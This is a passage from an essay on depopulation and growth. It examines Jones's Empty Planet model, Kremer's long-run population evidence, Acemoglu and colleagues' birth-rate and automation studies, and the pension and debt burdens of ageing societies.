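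Jones also leaves out machines and land, but including them would probably not make his model much less gloomy. If half the people disappeared, the rest would have twice as many machines and twice as much land each. In a 2017 model by the economists Hiroaki Sasaki and Keisuke Hoshida, income per person keeps growing for this reason, but they assumed that machines never wear out. Machines lose 3 to 5 per cent or more of their value each year, so if population falls by 1 per cent a year, most of the extra machines wear out before anyone benefits. Land does last, but Jones asks whether a lone Robinson Crusoe with the whole planet to herself would be extremely rich. If land is a poor substitute for labour, even unlimited land per person adds only a limited amount to income.

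### Why delay could close off a return to growth

In the model so far, population falls whatever anyone does. Jones then lets people choose how many children to have, with everyone dividing their time between producing goods and raising children. Parents value having descendants but ignore the chance that their children will have ideas that benefit strangers, so they have fewer children than would be best for everyone, including themselves.

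Jones compares parents' choices with those of an imaginary planner who cares about the same things but also counts the value of the ideas people produce. The number of children the planner wants depends on "knowledge per person", x = A^β/N^λ. In this version of the model, productivity growth is 1/x, so productivity grows by 1 per cent a year when x is 100 and by 0.1 per cent when x is 1,000.

While the population shrinks and knowledge accumulates, x keeps rising. As it rises, each additional child adds less to the world's knowledge but takes just as much time to raise. At first the planner would subsidise families generously. If society waits long enough, the planner no longer thinks it worthwhile to raise enough extra children to stop the decline, and the population heads towards zero even under the best possible policy.

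In Jones's numerical version of the model, without a planner, parents spend an eighth of their time on children and population falls by half a per cent a year. A planner who took over early enough would move the world towards permanent growth of 1.16 per cent a year in population and 0.43 per cent a year in income. The planner can still achieve this after productivity growth has slowed to 0.25 per cent a year, but not once it has fallen to about 0.1 per cent. Once the planner starts to prefer a shrinking population, income can rise by only another 31 per cent in total.

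Jones doesn't say when the world would reach the point of no return, but his equations imply that it would take about 240 years if productivity growth started at 1 per cent a year. By then, population would have fallen by 70 per cent. A few governments failing to act would therefore not be enough to rule out a return to growth.

"Trapped" is also an odd description, because the planner prefers this outcome. It values having descendants no more than parents do, and it wants more children than they do only because of the value of ideas. If it cared enough about future people for their own sake, it would never choose a shrinking population, however much knowledge already existed. Kortum noticed that at the tipping point the planner is indifferent between endless growth and an empty planet. If that seems wrong, he argued, economists should change the planner's preferences or reconsider their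 dislike of slow growth.

### Where past growth came from

Population growth accounts for surprisingly little of past economic growth, if long-run growth depends on the number of people. Jones breaks down by source the growth in American income per person, which has averaged about 2 per cent a year since the 1950s.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Larger share of people doing research | 0.7 |
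| More education | 0.5 |
| Better use of talent and other resources | 0.3 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| Larger share of people in paid work | 0.2 |

Better use of talent here mostly means less discrimination against women and Black Americans, who could increasingly take jobs that suited their abilities. Jones calls these figures a back-of-the-envelope calculation. He assumes that γ is one third, so labour-force growth of 1 per cent a year contributes about 0.3 percentage points, and he attributes the rest of the growth in ideas to the rising research share. If he has underestimated γ, population growth contributed more than he calculates.

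On these figures, four-fifths or more of past growth came from something other than population, but every other item in the table has a limit. People can't spend more than their whole lives at school, and the share of people with jobs can't exceed 100%. A shrinking world may therefore not be able to rely on better education and more research indefinitely. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, had already attributed more than three-quarters of growth since 1950 to education and research intensity, and expected American growth to slow as these effects faded.

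Education has already levelled off in the United States. Americans born in the 1880s had about 7 years of schooling and those born in the 1970s had nearly 14, but later generations haven't had more. Once every other source of growth runs out, the growth rate in Jones's model equals γ times the population growth rate. That would be about 0.3 per cent a year if population grew by 1 per cent a year, and it would tend to zero if population were constant.

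In principle, better education could make up for the falling number of researchers indefinitely, but only if each generation learned faster than the one before. Jones asks whether a child whose parents know twice as much as another's learns twice as much in an hour of school. If not, twenty years of education improves a researcher by a fixed amount, which raises the level at which technology stalls but doesn't prevent the stall.

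In *May Human Capital Rescue the Empty Planet?*, Boikos, Bucci and Sequeira (2022) add education and class sizes to growth models with a falling population. They find that education can overcome the Empty Planet result under conditions they consider mild. A shrinking population could give each child more teaching, but Jones thinks the evidence rules out permanent growth in what people can learn, since schooling rose for most of the twentieth century and American growth did not accelerate.

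### Raising the share of people who do research

Research has much more room to expand than education. Jones estimates that the world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, or about 0.12 per cent of 8.3 billion people. By raising that share, a shrinking population could keep as many researchers as now for a long time.

Suppose that population falls by 1 per cent a year and that β is 3 and λ is 1, as before. The number of researchers stays constant if their share of the population rises by 1 per cent a year. At that rate, it would take 373 years for the share to reach 5 per cent, or roughly one worker in ten if half of the population works. But to keep productivity growing at 1 per cent a year, the number of researchers has to grow by 3 per cent a year, so their share has to rise by 4 per cent a year.

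Such a rise would continue the recent trend. Research employment in the rich countries of the OECD, China and Russia combined grew by 3 per cent a year between 2003 and 2018. In the OECD countries alone, growth slowed from 4.1 per cent a year before 2003 to 2.8 per cent afterwards.

| Share of people doing research | Years until the share stops rising | Productivity at the ceiling, as a multiple of today's |
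|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.12% | – | 1.6 |
| Rises 1% a year to 5% | 373 | 2.5 |
| Rises 4% a year to 1% | 53 | 2.7 |
| Rises 4% a year to 5% | 93 | 4.0 |

In the last row, productivity grows by 1 per cent a year for 93 years, as it would if the population weren't shrinking. By then 3.3 billion people are left and 164 million of them are researchers. After that, researchers' share of the population can't rise any further, so their number falls with the population, and productivity rises by only another 59 per cent.

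Past some point above 5 per cent, raising the share of people who do research would lower income per person. If the share kept rising to half, productivity would end up about seven times as high as today. But only the other half of the population would be making anything else, so income per person would be about 3.6 times today's, slightly less than if the share had stopped at 5 per cent.

These examples optimistically assume that the 164-millionth researcher is as good as the average one today and that nobody duplicates anyone else's work. Even so, they weaken premise 4 considerably. The premise is correct in the very long run, because no share can rise for ever. Over the next century it is far from obvious, since a determined effort to train and pay more researchers could offset a population decline of 1 per cent a year. Kortum wrote of Jones's model that such changes affect growth only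 temporarily but "push the problem further into the future". A century's delay matters a great deal to whether researchers will invent something before progress stops.

### Untapped talent

Jones thinks the most promising source of additional researchers is countries that have so far done little research. The United States, western Europe and Japan together have about a billion people, and China and India each have more than that. As poorer countries develop, he can imagine the number of researchers in the world rising by a factor of three or even seven. With γ at one third, this would eventually raise incomes everywhere by 44 or 91 per cent. If half of the effect came within a century, he reckons it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth.

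Women are another large pool of potential inventors. Jones cites work by Jean-Felix Brouillette, who found from patent records that women made up less than 3 per cent of American inventors in 1976 and still less than 12 per cent in 2016. If American women invented as often as men, the country would have at least three-quarters more inventors. Brouillette estimates that removing the barriers to women becoming inventors could add up to 0.3 percentage points a year to American growth over the next century.

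Many boys also miss the chance to become inventors. Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues found that children who grow up around inventors are much more likely to become inventors. Girls, poor children and children of some races have less contact with inventors, and they are less likely to invent anything than other children with the same maths scores.

All of these would raise the research share, so their effects don't add to those in the table. Having seven times as many researchers today would bring the share to a little under 1 per cent, close to the table's third row. That would require most of the world's talented people to have the opportunities that people in rich countries have now.

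China and India will also have fewer young people to train as their universities improve, because fertility in both countries is below replacement. As births shift towards sub-Saharan Africa, further growth in the share of people who do research will depend largely on African schools and universities, and on whether rich countries let African scientists in.

### Older researchers

A shrinking population is also older on average. If everyone worked from 25 to 65, people under 40 would make up 42 per cent of workers in a population growing by 1 per cent a year, 38 per cent in a constant one and 33 per cent in one shrinking by 1 per cent a year. If the population halved every 30 years, the figure would be 27 per cent. Jones counts people but ignores their ages. If young researchers produce more than their share of original ideas, progress would slow more than his equations imply. The shift in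 ages is fairly small, though, when the population shrinks by only 1 per cent a year.

Ageing would not necessarily reduce the share of people available for research. If everyone lived to 85, those aged 25 to 65 would make up about 47 per cent of the population whether it was constant or shrinking by 1 per cent a year. In the shrinking population, the smaller share of children would offset the larger share of retired people. Longer healthy lives could even add researchers by letting people work past 65.

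The supply of new researchers could begin to shrink decades before the world's population does, unless a larger share of each generation goes into research. Universities recruit from the young, and the number of 25-year-olds starts to fall 25 years after births do, when the total population may still be growing because of demographic momentum.

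## What the data say about population and innovation

Jones assumes in his models that more people find more ideas. This is hard to test because ideas cross borders and there is only one world to observe. Some economists have studied periods early enough in history that populations were isolated from each other. Others have compared modern countries and cities with different birth rates. They have much better data, but they are testing a different claim.

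### A million years of population growth

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, used population as a measure of technology. He assumed that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. He also assumed, like Malthus, that for most of history better technology led to more people rather than richer ones. Population should then grow faster the larger it gets:

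growth rate of population = g × p/(1 − α)

Here p is world population, g is inventiveness per person, and α measures how much output rises when more people work the same land. The population growth rate doubles whenever population doubles, whereas in exponential growth it stays constant.

The early figures are rough guesses, but the pattern is clear. Population grew by less than 0.001 per cent a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, by 0.037 per cent from then until the year 1, and by 0.073 per cent from then until 1600. In the 1960s it grew by 2 per cent. Over the whole record, each additional billion people went with annual growth 0.52 percentage points faster, with a standard error of 0.03. (A standard error measures uncertainty. The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate.)

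The Malthusian assumption has held up well. Ashraf and Galor (2011) found in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* that pre-industrial societies with better technology or more productive land had denser populations but not noticeably higher incomes.

Technological progress might also have sped up on its own, with each invention making the next one easier and population growing as a result. Kremer replies that this explanation fits the long record only if a doubling of technology makes it improve about eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but growth did not accelerate like that.

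Kremer also combined the historical pattern with modern growth rates to estimate how quickly ideas get harder to find. His estimates are equivalent to a β of 0.6 and a λ of 1.2 in Jones's notation, whereas Jones uses a β of 3. Kremer's values raise the ceiling on income in Jones's main example from 1.6 times today's level to about twice today's level. His evidence therefore supports premise 3 but makes its consequences slightly milder.

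The pattern broke down after the 1960s, when population growth began to slow because richer people were having fewer children. Population has been useless as a measure of technology since then, so this test cannot cover the period that matters most for Hanson's argument.

### Regions cut off by rising seas

When the last ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, the sea covered several land bridges and almost ended contact between five inhabited regions. Kremer compared the regions as they were in about 1500, just after Columbus's voyage. The last column shows what his model predicts if he chooses g to match the Old World.

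| Region | Land area, million km² | People per km² around 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | – |

Technology followed the same order as land area. The Old World was the most advanced. The Americas came next, with farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunters and gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If land area were unrelated to technology, the four regions that still had people would fall into this order by chance only one time in 24.

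A one-in-24 chance is suggestive, but four or five cases are too few to separate the effect of population from the effects of other differences between the regions. For example, the Old World also had most of the large animals that people could domesticate. The model's estimate for the Americas is about six times too low, and the value of g that fits the Old World is about six times the value implied by the million-year record. Kremer attributes part of this second gap to the spread of technology between regions.

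He did not expect the same pattern among modern countries. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but was much richer, because it had the skills and institutions to use technology from around the world. In poor countries, a larger population might even reduce invention by lowering incomes and leaving fewer people able to do research. A modern country with few births and fast growth therefore does not contradict his theory.

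### Lower birth rates and faster growth

Acemoglu and colleagues found exactly that combination. They measure the birth rate as births per 100 people in a year, which for the world fell from 3.78 in 1950 to 1.71 in 2025. They then relate each country's birth rate in 1950 to its growth between 1970, when those babies were starting work, and 2020:

growth in GDP per adult = a + k × (birth rate in 1950) + controls

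"Adult" here means anyone aged 20 to 70. The constant a is the same for every country, and k is the effect to be estimated. The regression uses birth rates instead of population because growth can raise population by attracting migrants, but growth after 1970 can't have caused births in 1950. The controls always include GDP per adult in 1970 and the numbers of younger and older adults.

They repeated the exercise for 722 American commuting zones, areas where most residents both live and work. They related birth rates in 1940 to wage growth between 1960 and 2020, adjusting for changes in the workforce's age, sex, race and education. The table gives k with its standard error in brackets.

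| Controls added | 107 countries | US commuting zones |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.23 (0.11) | −0.15 (0.04) |
| Education | −0.17 (0.11) | −0.12 (0.03) |
| Urbanisation | −0.21 (0.11) | −0.15 (0.04) |
| Region | −0.17 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.03) |
| All at once | −0.04 (0.12) | −0.07 (0.02) |

The first country figure means that one fewer birth per 100 people in 1950 was associated with GDP per adult about 26 per cent higher in 2020, or growth 0.46 percentage points a year faster. In 1950 the United States had 1.6 fewer births per 100 people than Mexico. On this estimate, that gap accounts for about three-quarters of the difference in their later growth rates.

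The main problem is the country result in the last row. Economics blogger Noah Smith objects that it loses statistical significance when controls are added. He argues that if the factors economists can measure weaken the result this much, factors they can't measure might account for the rest. He is particularly surprised that the analysis leaves out institutions, which Acemoglu has spent much of his career describing as the main cause of prosperity.

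When Acemoglu and colleagues add every control at once, their estimate moves close to zero. They say that they lose identification, meaning that too little independent variation in birth rates remains. If that were the whole explanation, the standard error should have risen sharply, but it rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026) calls the findings robust to controls for education, urbanisation and regional trends, which is true when the controls are added one at a time but not when they are all added together.

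They get more precise results by splitting the half-century into two 25-year periods. The estimate is then −0.22 (0.05), shrinking to −0.11 (0.06) with all controls. Allowing each country its own growth trend shrinks it to −0.09 (0.08). They also weight countries by population, but two of the five weighted 50-year estimates, including the one with all controls, are identical to the unweighted ones in every reported figure. This looks like a copying error, so the weighted check adds little.

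The timing is more persuasive evidence that birth rates affect growth. Birth rates have no visible relationship with growth until the babies reach working age, and the relationship then strengthens for decades. If better government explained why low-birth countries grew faster, they should also have grown faster before the babies reached working age. But another cause that began to affect growth later could produce the same pattern.

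The American result holds up better when controls are added, but cities exchange people and ideas. Smith points out that talented workers and knowledge industries gathered in places such as Boston and San Francisco after 1970, which would raise wages there regardless of their birth rates in 1940. Adjusting wages for education only partly corrects for this, because two graduates can differ greatly in skill. A Boston firm can also use its robots in Gary, Indiana, so local labour shortages needn't determine where labour-saving machines are used.

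Fernández-Villaverde, whom Smith quotes at length, has the different worry that birth rates in 1950 were much higher than today's, and that hardly any country has yet experienced generations that shrink by half or more. Acemoglu and colleagues did repeat the analysis for countries that already had low fertility and long lives by 1990, and found a similar effect of −0.21 (0.10), but the birth rates in that test still date from 1950 and 1975. They accept that their evidence does not cover rapid ageing of the kind China faces. According to MIT's summary of their work, technology may also respond differently in the age of AI.

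### Whether total output falls

Hanson expects innovation to fall in proportion to the size of the world economy, so total output matters to his argument more than output per adult. Acemoglu and colleagues found almost no relationship between birth rates and total GDP. Countries with lower birth rates had fewer workers by 2020, but each worker produced enough extra to make up the difference.

Smith objects that failing to find an effect doesn't show that there is none. The estimate is −0.006 with a standard error of 0.13, so the effect of one birth fewer per 100 people might have been anywhere from lowering total GDP by about 22 per cent to raising it by about 30 per cent. The version with two 25-year periods is more informative, because it suggests that total GDP was slightly higher in countries with fewer births.

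This weakens Hanson's inference that fewer people will mean a smaller economy, at least for the first few decades and for countries that can import technology. The inference still holds for a country whose population keeps halving, because output per person would have to double each time to keep total output constant.

### Scarce workers and labour-saving machines

Acemoglu and colleagues think that firms respond to a shortage of young workers by automating their jobs. The idea is old. Some economic historians credit labour shortages with the early mechanisation of American industry, and Robert Allen attributes Britain's industrial revolution partly to high wages. American farms also mechanised after the government stopped admitting Mexican seasonal workers in the 1960s.

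In their model, a firm designs machines and chooses how many tasks to automate. The percentage change in output for each 1 per cent change in the number of young workers is

s × (1 − e₁/e₂)

where s is the share of output that young workers earn. The term e₁ measures how much further automation lowers the value of an extra young worker, and e₂ measures how quickly the gains from further automation diminish. If nobody automated in response, a loss of 1 per cent of young workers would cost s per cent of output. If e₁ is larger than e₂, the bracket is negative and losing young workers raises output. This is possible in the model because the firm starts out automating too little, since it captures only part of the benefit.

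Fifty years after the birth rate falls by one point, the working-age population is about 16 per cent smaller. Labour earns about 60 per cent of output, so the direct loss of output is 9.6 per cent. New technology and equipment would have to make up that loss.

Over the 30 years after the smaller generations started work, countries with a birth rate one point lower gained about 16 per cent in total factor productivity, which is the part of output that workers and capital don't account for. Their stock of factories and equipment also grew, whereas standard growth theory predicts a fall. But total factor productivity also rises when a country copies foreign methods or moves workers out of badly run firms, so it is a poor measure of invention.

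The estimate for 60 American industries has the same sign, but it is smaller than its standard error. The abstract nonetheless reports higher productivity growth "across countries and industries".

Patents come closer to measuring invention. The next table shows how many percentage points higher each type's share of patents was where the birth rate had been one point lower.

| Type of patent | Countries | US commuting zones |
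|---|---|---|
| Computing and information technology | 10 (4) | 14 (5) |
| Automation | 7 (9) | 7 (5) |
| From labour-intensive industries | 11 (7) | 7 (6) |

Only the computing results are clearly different from zero. More importantly, all of these results are shares of patents. If a country's inventors filed half as many patents as before, but a larger fraction involved computers, this measure would show an increase in labour-saving invention. The patent data suggest that scarce workers change what people invent, but they don't show whether people invent more.

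High-tech products also made up a larger share of exports in countries with fewer births, by 12 percentage points (2) for each one-point difference in the birth rate. In American commuting zones with fewer births, workers reportedly moved into research-intensive industries. The graph shows this, but the appendix table gives the opposite sign, possibly because two of its columns are swapped.

### Fewer people or fewer young people

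A fall in births makes a population both smaller and older. Acemoglu and colleagues used deaths in the Second World War to separate these effects. Soldiers were mostly young men, so military deaths made young workers scarce, while civilian deaths reduced the population at all ages. The table shows the approximate percentage change associated with the loss of each 1 per cent of a country's 1935 population.

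| | Share of adults aged 20–45 in 1955 (18 countries) | GDP per person in 1985 (31 countries) | GDP per person in 1985 (18 countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military deaths | −2.8 (1.1) | +9.1 (3.7) | +4.5 (2.5) |
| Civilian deaths | −0.3 (0.6) | −3.6 (2.7) | −4.6 (1.8) |

Countries that lost soldiers were later richer, and countries that lost civilians were later poorer. With so few countries, other differences between them could easily explain this pattern. Poland and Yugoslavia lost very many civilians, then spent four decades under communist governments. West Germany and Japan lost many soldiers, then rebuilt quickly in alliance with the United States. A study of French regions after the First World War avoids some of these problems by staying within one country. It found that regions with more military deaths later patented more labour-saving technology.

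If the war results are right, they support premise 3 more than the rest of the study does. A scarcity of young workers raises income, but a smaller population with the same age mix lowers it. The automation model has the same implication. A firm gains more from automating when its customers buy more, but the cost of designing a machine is fixed. If the numbers of young workers, older workers and machines all halve, the gain also halves, so the firm automates less.

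The model holds the number of older workers fixed, which its designers consider reasonable for about fifty years after births fall. After that, the small generations grow old too. If fertility then stays constant below replacement, the age mix stabilizes while the population keeps shrinking. Young workers stop getting scarcer relative to older ones, so the incentive to automate stops growing, but the market for each new machine keeps getting smaller. Hanson's pause would occur mostly in this later period.

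Smith also argues that firms invest in machines because they expect people to buy the output, and a smaller population buys less. He cites an earlier study by Acemoglu and Joshua Linn, which found that drug companies develop more new medicines for age groups whose populations are growing.

### Studies that find harm from ageing

Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and David Powell found that ageing slowed economic growth in American states between 1980 and 2010. They predicted each state's ageing from its earlier age structure, so that people moving to booming states would not distort the results. When the share of people over 60 rose by 10 per cent, GDP per person was about 5 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been.

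Acemoglu and colleagues reproduced this estimate of −0.55 (0.17), then tested two changes to the method. Removing the controls for each state's mix of industries changed the estimate to −0.03 (0.25). Keeping those controls but excluding Alaska, Hawaii and Washington DC gave −0.35 (0.25). Making both changes gave +0.09 (0.29). They conclude that the original result isn't robust.

The finding is certainly fragile, but the new estimates are so imprecise that none rules out a sizeable harm. Acemoglu and colleagues' result also weakens under the same treatment. Adding the industry controls to their commuting-zone analysis shrinks the estimated effect of birth rates from −0.11 to −0.07, and also allowing each zone its own trend shrinks it to −0.02 (0.02).

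To explain Japan's long stagnation, Fumio Hayashi studied 52 countries that had low fertility and high life expectancy by 1990. Where the ratio of people aged 50–79 to those aged 20–49 was 10 per cent higher, annual growth over the next 30 years was about 0.35 percentage points slower. Acemoglu and colleagues object that he compares a growth rate with the level of ageing. When they compared growth with the change in ageing, the negative relationship disappeared.

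The right method depends on the theory being tested. If an older workforce is less productive, ageing should lower output while it is happening, and Acemoglu and colleagues have the right comparison. Hayashi argues that young workers do the research, so growth is slower for as long as there are few of them. In Jones's models, too, the number of people looking for ideas determines how fast the stock of ideas grows. A test of that theory should relate growth to a level, as Hayashi did.

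A third study, by Yunus Aksoy and colleagues, followed rich countries from 1970 to 2014. Smith reports that they found slower growth where fertility and population growth were low. Acemoglu and colleagues did not re-estimate this study's results. They said only that such studies typically cover shorter periods and don't focus on birth rates.

Earlier evidence also supports Acemoglu's view. China's one-child policy applied to the Han majority, and between 1978 and 1998 the economies of provinces with a larger Han share of the population grew faster. But many of those provinces are on the coast, where market reforms and foreign trade expanded first.

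Nobody has shown convincingly that low birth rates help or harm a single country's growth over a few decades. The optimistic study covers more places and a longer period, but its country-level estimate depends too much on the choice of controls to settle the question.

### What comparing countries leaves out

Even a perfect comparison of countries would miss a loss of ideas that affected them all equally. Suppose smaller generations around the world had delayed the microchip by ten years. South Korea and Nigeria would both have grown more slowly, but the difference between their growth rates might not have changed. In the equation for growth, the delay would lower a, the constant common to all countries, and leave k unchanged. The studies of ageing that compare states or countries within the same years have the same limitation.

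The findings of Acemoglu and colleagues count against models in which a country's growth depends on its own population. In the models of Jones and Kremer, however, growth depends on the population of all the places that share ideas. Geruso and Spears likewise stress that progress depends on more than national population. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore go too far when they say their findings are inconsistent with models in which larger populations drive growth.

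Jones's equations give a rough idea of how large the hidden loss could be. If the annual birth rate fell everywhere by one birth per 100 people, a constant population would begin to shrink by about 1 per cent a year. With a β of 3, the loss would be roughly this much.

| Years after the smaller generations start work | Shared loss of income per person |
|---|---|
| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 200 | 20% |
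| 500 | 37% |

The baseline estimate from the country comparison is a gain of 26 per cent. If that gain were real, permanent and available to every country at once, it would outweigh the shared loss for about two centuries. With all the controls, the gain is 4 per cent, and the loss would overtake it within fifty years. Weighing the gain against the loss in this way is rough, because differences in birth rates between countries narrowed over time, whereas the modelled decline goes on for ever. But it shows how fewer births could make a country richer than its neighbours for generations and eventually leave the whole world poorer.

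The shared effect could also be a gain. When Japanese firms build robots because Japan is short of workers, firms in countries with plenty of workers can buy the robots too. That benefit would also go into the constant, so comparing countries would not reveal it. If most of the world became short of young workers at once, far more inventors would be working on ways to replace them than in any period the data cover.

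### Estimates that build in the effect on ideas

Weil expects low fertility to do only slight harm to American living standards. He considers five channels: technological progress, support for children and the elderly, the capital that new workers need, government debt, and natural resources. Including technological progress makes his conclusion stronger.

But it concerns Americans, and an effect that is small for one country could be much larger for the world. Suppose the United States employs a fifth of the world's researchers. If their number halves while everyone else's stays constant, the world loses a tenth of its researchers. If, as Jones assumes, doubling the number of researchers eventually raises income by about 26 per cent, this loss leaves income everywhere 3 or 4 per cent lower than it would have been. If the number of researchers halves in every country, income ends up 21 per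 cent lower.

In *Is Less Really More?*, Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues (2025) compare how global depopulation and a world population that stabilises above today's level would affect the climate and income. The two populations differ by billions of people in 2200, yet they find that temperatures differ by less than a tenth of a degree. Population changes slowly, so the two paths separate mostly after the decades when emissions per person are highest.

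The team weighs the tiny climate benefit of a smaller population against the innovation that would be lost, and finds that the larger, stable population would be richer on average. Kuruc (2026), a member of the team, argues more generally that the direct environmental benefits of a smaller population would be negligible, and that sustainability depends on things like ingenuity and public money, which a shrinking population doesn't help provide.

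The climate result removes a common reason for thinking that the benefits of depopulation would make up for its harms. The income result isn't evidence for premise 3, because the link from people to ideas is an assumption of the model. The same is true of Eden and Kuruc (2023), who weigh the benefit of more inventors against the drawback of sharing limited natural resources among more people. With plausible numbers, they find that a larger population makes people richer in the long run. Resource scarcity alone therefore probably doesn't defeat premise 3, but neither model gives a reason to believe that more people means more ideas.

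### Evidence about the world frontier

Hanson's argument depends on how fast the world as a whole finds new technology, and each kind of evidence bears on that differently.

| Evidence | What it can say about the frontier | What it can't say |
|---|---|---|
| Kremer's history | Over thousands of years, larger populations with no outside contact got further | How invention responds when a population with universities and laboratories shrinks |
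| Acemoglu and colleagues on growth | Countries short of young workers may adopt labour-saving technology faster | Whether the world produces less technology to adopt |
| Acemoglu and colleagues on patents | Scarce labour may steer inventors towards computing | Whether the number or value of inventions rises |
| Maestas, Hayashi and Aksoy on ageing | An older workforce may slow growth where it lives | How much slower everyone else grows as a result |
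| Weil | Low American fertility probably costs Americans little | What happens if nearly every country has low fertility |
| Budolfson and colleagues | If the theory is right, lost innovation matters more than the climate benefit | Whether the theory is right |

Only Kremer's evidence compares whole populations that produced their own ideas, and it favours premise 3. The modern data don't contradict that premise, but they don't measure the size of the effect. A direct test would need a period when the number of people looking for ideas fell worldwide. The modern record has no such period, because the number of researchers has kept growing even as birth rates have fallen.

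## Whether a shrinking society would become unstable or lose technology

A world with less innovation could still be comfortable, since income per person never falls in Jones's models. Premise 5 is that the outcome would be worse than that, and people who believe it worry about different dangers. Governments might be unable to afford support for the old, voters might turn against liberal institutions once living standards stopped rising, and societies might forget how to make things they make now.

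### Fewer workers for each retired person

Most public pensions are pay-as-you-go, which means that this year's workers pay this year's pensioners. If there are D retired people per worker, and a pension is worth a share b of the average wage, workers must contribute a share

c = b × D

of their wages. Low fertility raises D, because each generation of workers is smaller than the one it supports. But if fertility stays constant below replacement, the age mix eventually settles and D stops rising. The table shows where it settles if everyone works from 20 to 65 and dies at 85, and pensions are worth 40 per cent of the average wage. The last column gives the retirement age that would bring D back to the level of a constant population.

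| Population | Retired people per 100 workers | Under-20s per 100 workers | Contribution rate | Retirement age that restores D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 44 | 44 | 18% | 65 |
| Falls 1% a year | 61 | 32 | 24% | 69 |
| Halves every 30 years | 91 | 20 | 36% | 73 |

Lindsey (2023), in *The global fertility collapse*, warns that the ratio of old people to workers will keep climbing until the tax burden becomes unbearable. The ratio would keep climbing only if fertility kept falling, or if people lived ever longer without working longer. When the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year, people can avoid the extra contributions by working four more years. South Korea's problem is much harder, since its population is on course to more than halve each generation.

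When the population falls by 1 per cent a year, having fewer children to support offsets most of the added burden of supporting retired people. But this helps families more than governments, because parents pay for much of a child's upbringing while taxpayers pay for pensions and medical care. *Low Fertility and Fiscal Sustainability* (Dettling and Pardue, 2026) reports that US federal spending per elderly person was nearly $30,000 in 2019, more than five times the spending per child.

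The number of Americans over 64 per 100 people aged 20 to 64 is expected to rise from 34 in 2024 to 44 in 2055. Spending on Social Security and Medicare, the main federal programmes for the old, rose from about 6 per cent of GDP in 2000 to almost 9 per cent in 2023. It would reach 12.6 per cent by 2055, or 9.8 per cent if the ratio of old to working-age people stayed at its 2024 level. That difference is large enough to determine whether the federal debt stabilises or grows from nearly 100 per cent of GDP to more than 150 per cent.

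Today's low birth rate has little to do with this. Until about 2035 most of the extra spending comes from the large generations born in the 1960s, and after that it comes mainly from longer lives. Dettling and Pardue also estimated that if American fertility jumped from 1.6 to 2.1 in 2026 and stayed there, the budget would be worse for three decades. Children born now won't pay taxes for about twenty years, and federal spending on children would be 2.0 per cent of GDP in 2055 instead of 1.5. In the third decade, new workers would reduce the annual deficit by about 0.3 per cent of GDP, too little to cover the cost. Social Security's trust fund would run out in 2034 either way.

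Paying parents enough to cause such a jump would cost far more. Dettling and Pardue cite Lyman Stone's estimate of $250 billion to $1 trillion a year. They put this at 0.8 to 1 per cent of GDP, but a trillion dollars is more than 3 per cent of American GDP. Higher fertility would eventually help, cutting Social Security's annual shortfall from 7.4 to 3.5 per cent of taxable wages by 2099. But a government worried about its debt in the 2040s would still have to raise taxes or cut spending long before then.

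Debt is harder to adjust than pensions because its size doesn't depend on how many people are left to repay it. To keep debt constant as a share of GDP, a government needs a surplus before interest of roughly

s = (r − g) × d

where r is the interest rate, g is the growth rate of total GDP and d is debt divided by GDP. Fernández-Villaverde told Works in Progress that an economy with productivity growth of 2 per cent a year grows by 3 per cent if hours worked rise by 1 per cent, and by only 1 per cent if they fall by 1 per cent. With debt equal to a year's GDP, that change would require an extra 2 per cent of GDP in taxes or spending cuts every year. It would require less if interest rates fell too, as they might in an ageing world with plenty of savings and fewer places to invest them.

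### Japan and towns that lose their schools

Japan is further into this decline than any other large country. Its population peaked in 2008 at just over 128 million, and 29 per cent of its people are over 64. Income per person has grown slowly since the early 1990s, which many economists blamed on a financial crash and poor monetary policy. Fernández-Villaverde doubted that a crash could still be slowing growth after thirty years. He divided Japan's GDP by the number of people aged 15 to 64 and found that the country had done slightly worse than the United States but no worse than Germany, France or Italy.

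In 2004 Japan changed its pension system so that payments adjust to the country's demography. Pensioners now bear part of the cost of having fewer workers, and the system looks sound in projections for the next 75 years. Fernández-Villaverde regards Japan as the best case, because its voters accepted a painful reform that he doubts Spain, Italy or Mexico could agree on. Japan is also still early in its decline. By the start of 2023 it had lost almost three million people, only about 2 per cent of its peak population.

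Tokyo is still growing as Japan shrinks, but some towns are losing 30 or 40 per cent of their people, and with them the local high school and hospital. American school districts give a better idea of the cost, because 60 per cent of those with unchanged boundaries lost pupils between 1994 and 2019. Districts open schools more readily than they close them. In Kearney and Pardue's *Demographic Headwinds* (2026), the economist Jeffrey Clemens finds that a shrinking district that lost 10 per cent more pupils typically had a 4.1 per cent larger rise in spending per pupil. In growing districts, 10 per cent more pupils went with only a 1.1 per cent smaller rise.

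School districts that lose pupils can choose how many schools to close. Cleveland and St Louis each lost just over half of their pupils between 1999 and 2019. Cleveland went from 124 schools to 104, and its spending per pupil nearly doubled after inflation. St Louis went from 115 to 74, and its spending per pupil rose only modestly. Test scores were about equally poor in both cities.

Ageing makes governments choose between higher taxes, later retirement and smaller pensions, and a country that refuses to choose could have a debt crisis. None of this looks like the collapse of a society. Governments can still make these choices when the population declines gradually. Even a baby boom would come too late for today's governments to avoid them.

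### Whether tolerance depends on growth

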